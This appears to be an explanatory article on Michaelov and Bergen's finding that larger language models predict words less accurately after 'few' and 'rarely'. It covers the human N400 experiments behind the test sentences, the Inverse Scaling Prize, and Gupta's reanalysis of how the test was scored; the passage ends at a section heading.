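# Language models and the word "few": Michaelov and Bergen's inverse scaling result

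## The human experiment and the contest behind the study

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Larger models are usually better than smaller ones at this and at other tasks. In 2023 James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported an exception. Across 22 models, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones at predicting words after "few", "rarely" and similar expressions. When performance on a task falls as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. Michaelov and Bergen took their sentences from a 2010 experiment on how the human brain responds to the same expressions, and their paper cites a 2022 contest that offered money for examples of inverse scaling.

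### Quantifiers, prediction and surprisal

"Most sharks are harmless" and "few sharks are harmless" differ by a single word, but which one a swimmer believes may determine whether they stay in the water. Quantifiers are words that indicate how large a share of cases a statement covers. Speakers use most-type quantifiers, such as "most", "nearly all" and "often", when something holds for a large share of cases, and few-type quantifiers, such as "few", "hardly any" and "rarely", when it holds for a small share.

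Few-type quantifiers can mislead any person or model that predicts the next word from which words usually appear together. The typical word after "squirrels gather" is "nuts". But squirrels do gather nuts, so "few squirrels gather nuts" is false, and an atypical word such as "nails" makes a better sentence. A predictor that relies on the association between squirrels and nuts will get the sentence wrong, because the only cue against "nuts" is the word "few" near the beginning.

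A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Psycholinguists convert that probability into surprisal, which Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, define as the negative logarithm of the probability of a word given the words before it:

S(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A lower surprisal means that the model predicted the word more strongly. For example, after "most squirrels gather", a model might give "nuts" a probability of 1/4 and "nails" a probability of 1/1,024. With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 2 bits and 10 bits. If "few" replaces "most", the probability of "nuts" might halve to 1/8 (3 bits) and that of "nails" might double to 1/512 (9 bits). Both probabilities have moved in the right direction, but the model still rates "nuts" 64 times as likely as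 "nails". A shift like this is much easier to produce than a reversal, in which "nails" would become the more likely word, and the same distinction matters for the human data.

### What readers' brains did with "few"

The human counterpart of surprisal is the N400, a negative swing in the electrical activity at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Michaelov and Bergen stress that the N400 shrinks when the context has prepared the reader for the word, but does not grow when a specific prediction fails. It therefore reflects how little the reader had predicted the word that appeared, regardless of what else they expected. Surprisal has the same property, since it depends only on the probability the model gave the actual word, not on how it spread the remaining probability over other words.

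In 1992 John Kounios and Phillip Holcomb used the N400 to study when readers process a quantifier. Their sentences paired "all" or "no" with a related or unrelated ending, as in "no rubies are gems" and "no rubies are spruces". The quantifier did not affect the N400 at the last word, although participants then judged the sentences correctly. Kounios and Holcomb concluded that the early response reflects associations between words and that readers process the quantifier's meaning later.

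Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas tested ordinary, less absolute quantifiers in *Quantifiers more or less quantify on-line* (2010). They began with a plain experiment without quantifiers, in which participants read sentences such as "prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime", or the same sentence with "sheriffs" in place of "defendants". The typical noun drew the smaller N400, as expected. A further experiment put "most", "few" or a near-synonym at the front of such sentences. In the last one, "often" or "rarely" stood directly after the subject, which brought the quantifier closer to the noun that mattered. Urbach and Kutas also collected ratings of how plausible the sentences were. Their sentences about farmers show how the two measures came apart:

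| Sentence beginning | Plausibility, compared with the other noun after the same quantifier | N400 to the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Most farmers grow crops | higher | smaller |
| Most farmers grow worms | lower | larger |
| Few farmers grow crops | lower | still smaller, though by less than after "most" |
| Few farmers grow worms | higher | still larger |

The quantifier reversed the ratings but not the N400. "Crops" reduced the N400 less after "few" than after "most", and "rarely" had the same effect in the last experiment. The effect was too small to make "worms" reduce the N400 more than "crops" did.

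Psychologists call a plausibility rating an offline measure because readers give it after finishing the sentence, with time to put all the parts together. The N400 is an online measure because it registers what happens within about half a second of a single word, while the reader is still partway through the sentence. Urbach and Kutas concluded that readers interpret quantifiers partly as they read and finish interpreting them later. A small N400 means that a word's meaning came to mind easily, and after "farmers grow" the meaning of "crops" does so whether or not the sentence is true. The N400 results therefore don't imply that readers briefly thought "few farmers grow crops" was sensible and "few farmers grow worms" was odd.

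### When "few" takes full effect

Later experiments found conditions in which the N400 reversed along with the ratings. Urbach, Katherine DeLong and Kutas (2015) began with a sentence of context, such as "Alex was an unusual toddler", and followed it with a statement that most or few children prefer sweets or vegetables. The context gives a reason for using "few", because a reader who has just learned that Alex is unusual can expect to hear what other children do not like. The N400 then matched the offline ratings, but only when participants simply read the passages. When they also had to judge plausibility after each one, the partial pattern of 2010 returned. This is puzzling, because a task that asks about the meaning of a sentence should, if anything, make people attend to "few" more closely. Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016), in *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*,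 note that the 2015 paper offers no explanation for it.

Nieuwland (2016), in *Quantification, prediction, and the online impact of sentence truth-value*, attributed the mixed results to a confound. A quantifier changes both what a sentence means and how predictable the next word is. "Most farmers grow" makes "crops" predictable. "Few farmers grow" makes "crops" less predictable without making any other word likely, since "worms", "orchids" and "pearls" would all make the sentence true. Even a reader who has understood "few" perfectly therefore gets no help from prediction when reading the word that makes the sentence true.

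Nieuwland matched sentences on cloze probability, the share of people who supply a given word when asked to fill a gap, to separate meaning from predictability. One of his items was "few gardeners plant their flowers during the winter for best results", where the words before the gap leave only a handful of candidates. Averaged over all items, words that made a sentence true drew a smaller N400 after positive quantifiers but not after negative ones, whether or not participants had to verify the sentences. But as cloze probability rose, the reduction in N400 for true words became more similar for the two kinds of quantifier. On Nieuwland's account, people use a quantifier immediately when it forms part of a strong enough prediction about the coming word, but not otherwise.

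Freunberger and Nieuwland then played listeners the sentences from an earlier reading experiment, in which the words had appeared on a screen one at a time. They had 124 sets of sentences like "practically no postmen prefer delivering mail when the weather is bad", and data from 27 people. True words now produced a smaller N400 than false ones after both positive and negative quantifiers, and cloze probability no longer changed the size of that difference. They suggest that the rhythm and intonation of speech help people to predict. But the effect of truth only just passed their threshold for significance (a t-value of 2.14, where they required 2.00), and the reading and listening results come from different people. They also doubted that speech would help with every sentence. They note that almost anything could follow "almost no lifeguards protect", so they expected listeners to behave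 much like readers there.

There is therefore little doubt now that readers can use "few" immediately when the sentence or its context narrows down what may come next. The 2010 sentences, which Michaelov and Bergen gave to language models, mostly do not narrow this down.

They had done so once before the 2023 study, in a 2020 paper that ran stimuli from eleven N400 experiments, including the three by Urbach and Kutas, through two recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model that reads a sentence word by word. One network had learned from 90 million words or word-pieces and the other, a considerably larger network, from a billion. Both gave typical nouns lower surprisal than atypical ones, in agreement with the human N400. Neither showed the smaller effect that Urbach and Kutas had also found. Surprisal for typical nouns did not differ significantly between "most" and "few" (p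 = 0.107 and 0.249 for the two networks) or between "often" and "rarely" (p = 0.367 and 0.283). Michaelov and Bergen took this as a hint that the human response draws on a more explicit representation of quantity than the networks had acquired from text. But because the two networks differed in design and training data, comparing them cannot show whether a larger model of the same kind would close the gap or widen it.

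### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at New York University, ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It was open from 27 June to 27 October. In *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, a notice on the Association for Computational Linguistics website, the organisers said the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, was providing the prize money, and they encouraged people from linguistics, cognitive science and philosophy to enter.

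The contest organisers saw inverse scaling as a possible sign of misalignment, a mismatch between what training rewards and what people want from a model. Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the loss falls predictably as models get more parameters, data and computing power. But people want models to answer questions correctly or follow instructions, and these tasks differ from predicting human text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inverse Scaling*, the organisers' account of the contest, that a model does well on such tasks only to the extent that the training objective happens to encourage it. If performance gets worse as the loss improves, the objective may be actively rewarding the wrong behaviour. For example, a model that predicts human text well will also reproduce common misconceptions. More computing power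 would not fix a fault of this sort. Developers would have to change the data or the objective, or correct the behaviour in later training.

Inverse scaling is a reason to suspect the training objective, but it doesn't prove the objective is at fault, because a task can scale inversely for reasons that have little to do with it. McKenzie and colleagues give an extreme example: if you swap the answers to a set of easy true-or-false questions, larger models will almost certainly score worse than smaller ones. To guard against this, they had crowdworkers answer a sample of questions from every winning task, and the workers agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

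Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples, an explanation of why the task mattered, and plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed on it at different sizes. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a quirk of one company's models. They offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest had two rounds, and first-round entrants could use the reviewers' comments to improve their task and resubmit it. The first round drew 50 submissions and the second drew 49, including more than 80 different entries. The organisers awarded four third prizes to first-round entries and seven to second-round entries, for a total of 11, one more than they had planned.

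The organisers awarded no grand or second prizes because no task met the criteria. The entries had exposed real failures, some of practical importance, but the organisers judged that none was the robust and serious long-term problem required for the grand prize. Some of the downward trends also reversed in still larger models.

Several winners resemble the problem of "few" in that a familiar continuation competes with a small piece of text that should rule it out. In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow"; larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues attributed this to a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. The most similar task is probably NeQA, which inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. The organisers'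 explanation was that a model can mistake the negated question for the easier one without "not" and answer that instead.

None of the eleven winning tasks was about quantifiers, and neither Michaelov nor Bergen is among the winning authors. Their 2023 paper cites the Prize but does not mention an entry of their own.

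## The test of 22 language models

For their 2023 paper, *"Rarely" a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen ran sentences from the 2010 experiment through 22 transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all recent language models. The models belong to five series, and those within a series share a basic design and differ mainly in size. Size is therefore a more likely explanation for differences within a series than it was for differences between the only two networks Michaelov and Bergen compared in 2020, which were unrelated.

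### Sentences, models and scoring

The 960 test sentences come from 120 frames, each made of a subject and a verb, such as "squirrels gather". Each frame has eight versions, which combine four quantifiers (two most-type and two few-type) with two final words (one typical and one atypical). *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023), a reanalysis that disputes what the test measured, gives the example of "postmen carry", with the quantifiers "most", "almost all", "few" and "almost no" and the final words "mail" and "oil".

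The 22 models belong to five series and range from 117 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Four series were trained only to predict text: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, GPT-Neo and GPT-J (counted here as one series) from the research group EleutherAI, and Meta's OPT. The fifth, OpenAI's first InstructGPT models, consists of GPT-3 models trained further to follow requests.

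To score a model, Michaelov and Bergen compared the surprisal of the typical word with that of the atypical word after the same opening. Where a model splits a word into pieces, they added up the surprisals of the pieces, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities. The invented figures for squirrels from the previous section would give these scores:

| Opening | Surprisal of "nuts" | Surprisal of "nails" | Preferred word | Correct? |
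|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most squirrels gather | 2 bits | 10 bits | nuts | yes |
| Few squirrels gather | 3 bits | 9 bits | nuts | no |

Most-type accuracy is the share of the 240 most-type openings after which the model prefers the typical word. Few-type accuracy is the share of the 240 few-type openings after which it prefers the atypical word. Sensitivity is stricter because the model has to be right after both quantifiers in a matched pair, such as "most" and "few". The model in the table fails on sensitivity even though "few" moved both of its surprisals in the right direction.

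A much weaker model that has hardly learned what squirrels do might give "nuts" a surprisal of 12.5 bits and "nails" 12 bits, whether the quantifier is "most" or "few". It would be wrong after "most" and right after "few" without having used either word.

### Accuracy after "few" and "most"

Few-type accuracy fell from the smallest to the largest model in every series. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 240, calculated from the percentages.

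| Series | Parameters | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million to 1.5 billion | 14.2% (34) | 8.8% (21) |
| GPT-3 | about 2 to 175 billion | 9.2% (22) | 3.8% (9) |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million to 6 billion | 17.9% (43) | 6.2% (15) |
| OPT | 125 million to 13 billion | 12.9% (31) | 3.3% (8) |
| InstructGPT | about 2 to 175 billion | 17.9% (43) | 4.2% (10) |

Some models were small exceptions and did slightly better than the next size down. Most-type accuracy rose with size and reached 97.5 per cent in the largest GPT-3. No model's sensitivity exceeded 5 per cent, or 12 of the 240 matched items.

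Random guessing would score 50 per cent on either type of sentence. Even the best score on few-type sentences is far below that, so the smallest models already chose the typical word in most of them.

The early InstructGPT results show little evidence that training to follow requests helped with "few". The smallest InstructGPT model got 43 few-type items right, against 22 for the smallest GPT-3, but the largest got only 10, against 9 for the largest GPT-3. The training may have helped little because an opening such as "few squirrels gather" contains no request. McKenzie and colleagues found that similar fine-tuning had mixed effects on the prize tasks. It made inverse scaling worse when models had to repeat a sentence without correcting its errors, while OpenAI's fine-tuned series showed U-shaped scaling on negated questions.

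### Why the two accuracies move in opposite directions

The rise after "most" and the fall after "few" are not independent findings. On each matched item a model can do one of four things, and the published scores are enough to work out how often two of the models did each:

| Preferred after most-type | Preferred after few-type | Correct for | GPT-3 175B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical | atypical | both | 6 | 0 |
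| typical | typical | most-type only | 228 | 232 |
| atypical | atypical | few-type only | 3 | 8 |
| atypical | typical | neither | 3 | 0 |

Adding the two accuracies together counts the top row twice, the middle rows once and the bottom row not at all. The total must therefore equal the number of items, plus the top row, minus the bottom row. As shares of all items:

most-type accuracy + few-type accuracy = 1 + sensitivity − share of items where the preference flips the wrong way

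For the largest GPT-3 this gives 234 + 9 = 240 + 6 − 3. OPT 13B got 232 and 8 right, which add up to 240, and its sensitivity was zero. It therefore had no wrong-way flips either, so the quantifier never changed its choice.

A model like OPT 13B, which never changes its choice when the quantifier changes, has a few-type accuracy of exactly one minus its most-type accuracy. If a larger version gets ten more most-type items right and still never changes its choice, it must get ten more few-type items wrong. The other models come close to this pattern because few of their choices depended on the quantifier in the right way.

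The identity also explains why the small models scored better. The smallest GPT-Neo got 43 few-type items right, but its sensitivity score means it was also right after the matching most-type quantifier on at most 12 of them. On at least 31, it preferred the atypical word after both quantifiers, which counts as right after "few" but wrong after "most". The same calculation holds for the smallest InstructGPT model. Both models did better after "few" mainly because they were worse at telling which word was typical.

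Across both types of sentence, no model can have got more than 52.5 per cent right. The largest GPT-3 got 243 of 480, or 50.6 per cent. None of the 22 models could fit words to quantifiers to any useful degree. Larger models did worse after "few", but that does not mean they were worse at the task overall.

### The full-stop experiment

Preferring "crops" after "few farmers grow" isn't necessarily a mistake, because the full sentence could be "few farmers grow crops in the winter", which is sensible. The human readers in the 2010 study faced the same uncertainty, since the sentences they read also continued after the noun, as in "prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime".

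Michaelov and Bergen ran a second experiment with a full stop after the final word, to rule out a continuation. The models process text from left to right, so the full stop can't change the surprisal of the word before it, but its own surprisal is added to the score. Suppose that after "few squirrels gather", "nuts" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "nails" has 9, and that the full stop adds 4 bits after "nuts" and 2 after "nails". The totals are 7 and 11 bits, so the ending with "nuts" is still more probable. McKenzie and colleagues suggested the same fix for Memo Trap, the task about altered quotations, because a model might be treating the familiar word as the start of a longer, original ending.

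The downward trend in few-type accuracy held except in the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, where accuracy rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent and from 8.3 to 11.2 per cent respectively. With 240 items, that is two and seven more correct answers. These gains could be the start of a recovery at large sizes, but they could just as easily be noise.

The full stop helped the two largest models a little. GPT-3 175B went from 9 correct few-type answers in the first experiment to 16 in the second, and the largest InstructGPT model went from 10 to 27. Some of their errors in the first experiment may therefore have been reasonable, because the sentence could have continued. But each model made about 230 errors in that experiment, so this explains only a small part of the result.

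### Typicality without quantifiers

Michaelov and Bergen attribute the result to larger models becoming more sensitive to typicality, while no model becomes very sensitive to quantifiers. The rise in most-type accuracy is good evidence that the preference for the expected word grows with model size. It is less clear that the models have learned typicality. Squirrels typically gather nuts, but the word "nuts" also often appears near "squirrels", and the test cannot separate these two explanations.

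A later experiment suggests that word association matters a good deal. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models pairs of sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence ended in an unrelated word ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the impossible one in a related word ("brake" instead of "explorer"). Neither event is typical, so a preference for typical events would not help. Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. A model that relies on related words would also predict "nuts" after "few squirrels gather", even if it had not learned what squirrels usually do.

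Low sensitivity to quantifiers means that the quantifier rarely changed which of the two words a model preferred. The quantifier could still affect the probabilities, as the squirrel example shows. Sensitivity also gets harder to achieve as the preference for the typical word grows. If "nuts" leads "nails" by 2 bits after "most", "few" has to erase that lead before the answer changes, and an 8-bit lead requires a shift four times as large. A larger model could therefore respond more strongly to "few" than a smaller one and still score no better.

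McKenzie and colleagues offer a more general account that fits the result fairly well. They describe a distractor task, in which an easy problem is part of a harder one or appears beside it. Small models can solve neither and answer more or less at random. Larger models learn the easy problem and confidently give its answer to the hard one. Here, the easy problem would be to choose the word that goes with squirrels, and the hard one would be to take account of "few" as well. Michaelov and Bergen's smallest models, with few-type accuracies between 9 and 18 per cent, were already well past the stage of answering at random. If the account is right, performance should recover once a model is large enough to solve the hard problem.

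### Do larger models read more like people?

Michaelov and Bergen also argued that the larger models' predictions resemble online human processing. The N400 to "crops" stayed smaller than the N400 to "worms" even after "few". A model shows the same ordering when it assigns "crops" a higher probability than "worms" after "few farmers grow". Larger models do this more consistently, so they are closer to the human response on this measure.

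In people, "few" made the N400 reduction for "crops" smaller. Accuracy and sensitivity cannot show whether a model has the same partial effect, because they compare two different words after one quantifier. Testing for it requires comparing the surprisal of one word after "most" and after "few". OPT 13B preferred the typical word after "few" on 232 of 240 items, which closely matches the human ordering but does not show whether the model also had the partial effect.

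Research on other sentences gives the claim mixed support, depending on how researchers measure online processing. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, three of the families in the quantifier study. The larger the model, the worse its surprisals fitted the time people spent reading each word. Larger models' surprisals were too low for nouns and adjectives, probably because the models had learned specialised knowledge from far more text than any person reads. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) reviews this work and gives a related explanation, that larger models predict rare words better than people can. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports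 a similar decline in fit to brain scans.

*Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to predict the N400 in nine earlier studies and reading times in four datasets. After the first 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, larger models predicted the N400 better and reading times worse. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that reading time depends more on surface statistics and the N400 more on meaning. N400 predictions may not keep improving with size indefinitely, since *The more human-like the language model* found that the best predictors of the N400 among 43 transformers were OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, which are mid-sized by the standards of the quantifier study.

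The claim of a resemblance is therefore reasonable for the N400 but doubtful for online processing in general. The nine N400 studies in the 2026 work did not include Urbach and Kutas's, so even that result does not show that larger models reproduce the partial effect of "few".

### Probable text and plausible text

Michaelov and Bergen also connected the result to outer misalignment, which the prize organisers defined as a training objective that does not lead to the behaviour people want. Training rewards a model for predicting probable text, but people usually want plausible text, meaning sentences that are true or make sense. If the probable text after "few" is not plausible, better prediction could produce worse sentences. In a separate 2023 paper on how performance changes during training, *Emergent Inabilities?*, they cite the quantifier result as a case of inverse scaling and warn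 that models may be getting worse at other tasks that nobody has thought to test.

One reader of the prize announcement doubted that a text predictor can fail in this way. The reader pointed out that GPT-3 will supply a remark by Otto von Bismarck about the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that nobody minds because GPT-3 was never meant to be truthful. A reply agreed that GPT-3 was not to blame and instead blamed the people who chose the objective or used the model for the wrong purpose. That seems right, and it doesn't undermine Michaelov and Bergen's argument, since outer misalignment concerns the choice of objective.

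A more serious difficulty is that nobody in this debate has shown which words the training objective rewards after "few squirrels gather". Few squirrels gather nails, but hardly anyone has a reason to write that. Someone might well write that few squirrels gather nuts in a particular park or month. If "nuts" is the more common continuation in ordinary text, the larger models are predicting it correctly, and more training of the same kind will keep them choosing it. That would be a real conflict between probable and plausible text. But it is also possible that atypical words are more common than typical ones after "few", and that the models have failed to learn this because such sentences are rare and add little to the training loss. In that case the objective already favours the right answer, and a large enough model might learn it. Counting the words that follow few-type quantifiers in a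 large collection of text would help to decide between these explanations. The 960 test sentences can't help with this because researchers wrote them for an experiment.

The argument also holds only if the smaller models were better at something people want. They chose the more plausible word after "few" more often than the larger models did, but mostly on items where they also chose the less plausible word after "most". A user who switched from a large model to a small one would get slightly better endings after "few" and worse ones after "most".

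Michaelov and Bergen acknowledged that they used only one set of stimuli and tested no model above 175 billion parameters. The single set of stimuli matters because its sentences are all short and have no context. According to Nieuwland, even a reader who understands "few" has little chance of predicting the next word in such sentences. The 240 items of each type also come from only 120 frames, so they provide less independent evidence than 240 unrelated items would.

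Testing models with more than 175 billion parameters could reverse the result. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) retested the eleven prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, and found that only four still showed inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on some of the tasks where performance recovered, including the negated questions, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. For quantifiers, the evidence was already thin above 13 billion parameters, where it came only from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had built from GPT-3.

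## The dispute over what the test measured

Michaelov and Bergen released the probabilities behind their scores. Gupta, then a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, used them in his own paper to argue that the inverse scaling came from a faulty test. He ran no models himself, so the dispute is only about how to score the same probabilities.

### Objections to the word pairs

When a model splits a word into pieces, Michaelov and Bergen score the word by adding up the surprisals of the pieces. Gupta argues that this penalises words with many pieces, and he divides the total by the number of pieces instead. But the sum is the better measure because it is essentially the surprisal of the whole word, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) explain in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*.

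Averaging can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives "mail", a single piece, a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. The other word has two pieces with probabilities of 1/64 and 1/2, so its probability is 1/128, or 7 bits. Its average is 3.5 bits per piece, so it would look like the preferred word even though its probability is one-eighth that of "mail".

Word probabilities from GPT models need a small correction because the models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so "mail" could be the start of "mailbags". When Pimentel and Meister applied this correction to two earlier studies, the measurements changed but the conclusions did not. Adding or averaging also makes little difference here, since Gupta's averaged scores differ only slightly from the original ones and show the same fall after "few".

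He also doubts that the words people find typical are typical for a model. He reports that in GPT-2 Large, the typical word was never among the 100 most likely continuations of any phrase in the dataset. That is surprising for a word like "mail" after "postmen carry". But it does little to weaken the test, which compares the typical word with one other word, not with the whole vocabulary.

His stronger objection is to "oil", which is only one of many things that postmen do not usually carry. If "few" makes "mail" less likely, the model has to move the lost probability to other words, but there are thousands of them and "oil" may get almost none. Nieuwland had pointed out the same problem for human readers, who cannot predict a particular word from "few farmers grow" either.

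Gupta's example does not support his argument. He suggests "fish" as a better atypical word than "oil" because GPT-2 Large assigns it a lower probability. But a less probable word would be less likely to rank above "mail" after "few", so this change would probably lower few-type accuracy further. Accepting any word more probable than "mail" would make the test far too easy, because by his count at least 100 words are already more probable than the typical one in GPT-2 Large without a quantifier.

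### What happens without the quantifier

In the paper's most important check, Gupta removed the quantifier, leaving phrases such as "postmen carry", and counted how often each model preferred the typical word and how often it preferred the atypical one. When plotted against model size, the two counts looked almost the same as the original curves for "most" and "few".

If a score hardly changes when you delete the word you are testing, differences in that score tell you little about how models handle the word. The objections about split words and "oil" concern individual items and might be met with better ones, but this check concerns the trend itself. Few-type accuracy falls with size because larger models more often prefer "mail" to "oil", and they would do so even if the sentence had no quantifier. The fall is therefore not evidence that larger models understand "few" less well than smaller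 ones.

Gupta concludes that the test measures typicality and not comprehension. Michaelov and Bergen had also attributed the trend to typicality. The test is still useful despite the check, because a model that understood "few" well would choose differently after "few postmen carry" than after "postmen carry", and its two curves would separate. The curves for these models lie close together because the models rarely change their choice, as their low sensitivity scores had already shown. Gupta objects to the two accuracy scores, not to sensitivity.

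His formula for few-type accuracy almost certainly contains a misprint, so anyone repeating his calculations should follow his prose instead. In the prose, a model is right after "few" when it gives "oil" a higher probability, and therefore a lower surprisal, than "mail". The printed inequality gives "oil" the higher surprisal. Under that version, his few-type scores would have risen with model size, but he reports that they fell. The same error appears in the check without quantifiers, where the conditions for the typical and the atypical word are identical.

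### Keeping the word and changing the quantifier

To avoid comparing "mail" with "oil", Gupta proposed two tests that compare the same word in two contexts. The argument about split words doesn't apply to these tests, since a word has the same number of pieces in both contexts.

The first, which can be called the swap test, replaces "most" with "few". "Mail" should become more surprising after the swap, and "oil" should become less surprising:

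S(mail | most postmen carry) < S(mail | few postmen carry)

S(oil | most postmen carry) > S(oil | few postmen carry)

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, use the same design to test what models know about the world. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. A model should give "the piano is right of Ali" a higher probability if he turned left. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, how common it is in ordinary text doesn't affect the comparison.

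Scores on the swap test rose with model size, reaching about 61 per cent for the largest GPT-3, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If Gupta paired the quantifiers as the original study did, there were 480 comparisons, and the largest GPT-3 got about 293 right, about 53 more than expected from guessing. Luck is an unlikely explanation for these scores because they improved with model size.

This comparison is also needed to look for the partial effect of "few" that Urbach and Kutas found in people's N400s. The largest GPT-3 seems to show a similar effect, but only somewhat more often than chance. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a shift of a hundredth of a bit counts as much as one of five bits.

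Gupta wrongly reads the 61 per cent as showing that the probabilities fail to reflect the quantifier's meaning in a majority of sentences, when a majority of the comparisons were correct. He may have meant to allow for guessing, since a model that responded correctly to the quantifier in 22 per cent of cases and guessed at random in the other 78 per cent would also score 61 per cent. But he does not make that argument or give evidence that the remaining answers were guesses.

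Gupta's other test, the addition test, starts from the bare phrase and adds a quantifier. Adding "most" should make "mail" less surprising and "oil" more surprising, and adding "few" should do the reverse. As models got larger, few-type scores rose and most-type scores fell. Gupta concluded that larger models understand "most" less well, and in his subtitle he calls this "another example of inverse scaling".

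| Score | A model is right when | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Original most-type accuracy | after "most postmen carry", "mail" is more probable than "oil" | rises |
| Original few-type accuracy | after "few postmen carry", "oil" is more probable than "mail" | falls |
| Swap test | replacing "most" with "few" makes "mail" less probable, or "oil" more probable | rises |
| Addition test, "most" | adding "most" makes "mail" more probable, or "oil" less probable | falls |
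| Addition test, "few" | adding "few" makes "mail" less probable, or "oil" more probable | rises |

The result for "most" is weaker than it looks, because "postmen carry mail" is already a generalisation. Such sentences, which linguists call generics, state a general truth without a quantifier and allow exceptions. In *Quantifying Generalizations*, Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024) treat a generic like "clocks are round" as equivalent to "most clocks are round", and expect a model that handles both correctly to assign them about equal surprisal.

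Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, offer some support for this from language models. They collected generics from web pages and Reddit and used the probabilities from three Mistral models to find whether "all", "most" or "some" fit each one best. "All" and "most" each fit best about 40 per cent of the time.

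If "most" adds little to the meaning of the bare phrase, there is no clear reason for it to make "mail" more probable. It might even make "mail" less probable, since saying that most postmen carry mail suggests that some do not. A larger model could fail this part of the addition test because it has learned how people use "most". "Few" changes the meaning of the bare phrase much more, so the rise in few-type scores is easier to interpret.

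### Can a preference for "most" explain the scores?

Collacciani and colleagues also rejected the more favourable half of Gupta's findings. In their tests, sentences with "most" tended to have lower surprisal than sentences with "few", regardless of which quantifier suited the sentence. A model with that bias would pass half of the swap test without understanding either word.

The four postmen sentences show how. The figures below are invented surprisals in bits, and the last column adds up each row.

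| Sentence | Quantifier | "postmen carry" | Final word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most postmen carry mail | 8 | 17 | 3 | 28 |
| Few postmen carry mail | 11 | 17 | 4 | 32 |
| Most postmen carry oil | 8 | 17 | 10 | 35 |
| Few postmen carry oil | 11 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

When whole sentences are compared, the model gives the version with "most" a higher probability than the version with "few" both times. This is right for "mail" and wrong for "oil", so the model scores one out of two. If it did the same for every pair of words, it would score exactly 50 per cent, as would a model that always favoured "few". Collacciani and colleagues attributed Gupta's scores, which they describe as consistently around 0.5, to this tendency to favour the same word every time.

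But Gupta measured surprisal only at the final word, while Collacciani and colleagues averaged it over every piece of the sentence, including the quantifier. In the table, "few" is 3 bits more surprising than "most" as the first word, which raises the average for both "few" sentences. That increase hides the effect on the final word, where "few" makes "mail" 1 bit more surprising and "oil" 1 bit less. When only the final word is scored, the same model gets both comparisons right.

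Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that the choice of measure can matter this much in a real model. They gave Mistral-7B sentences that people had written without a quantifier, and tested whether each original had lower surprisal than versions beginning with "all", "most" or "some". Choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time. With no surrounding text, the original had the lowest whole-sentence surprisal in 0.7 per cent of cases, and the lowest surprisal on the words after the verb in 34 per cent. With 128 tokens of preceding text, the figures were 32 and 45 per cent.

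A score of 0.7 per cent is so far below chance that it must reflect something other than meaning, perhaps how predictable the first word is. So if a quantifier doesn't affect whole-sentence surprisal, that doesn't show that the model has ignored it. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues did not test "few", so their result casts doubt on the method behind the objection but doesn't confirm Gupta's findings.

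A similar bias could still exist at the final word. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so "most" cannot make every word more likely than "few" does. But it could make both "mail" and "oil" more likely if "few postmen carry" favoured other words. The model would then pass with "mail" and fail with "oil", as Collacciani and colleagues describe.

Even so, a bias of this kind can only explain a score of 50 per cent. For each matched pair of quantifiers, a model can get both words right, one right or neither. Pairs with one right pull the score towards 50, and it rises above 50 only if "both" is more common than "neither":

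swap-test score = 50% + ½ × (share with both right − share with neither right)

The largest GPT-3 scored 61 per cent, so the share of pairs in which it got both words right was 22 percentage points higher than the share in which it got neither right. It must have got both right in at least 22 per cent of pairs, or about 53 of 240. The objection is strong for the scores close to 50, but it doesn't explain the best score or the improvement with size. Reporting how often each model got both words right would have settled most of the dispute, because a model that always favours "most" would score zero on that measure.

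### Shifting a preference and reversing it

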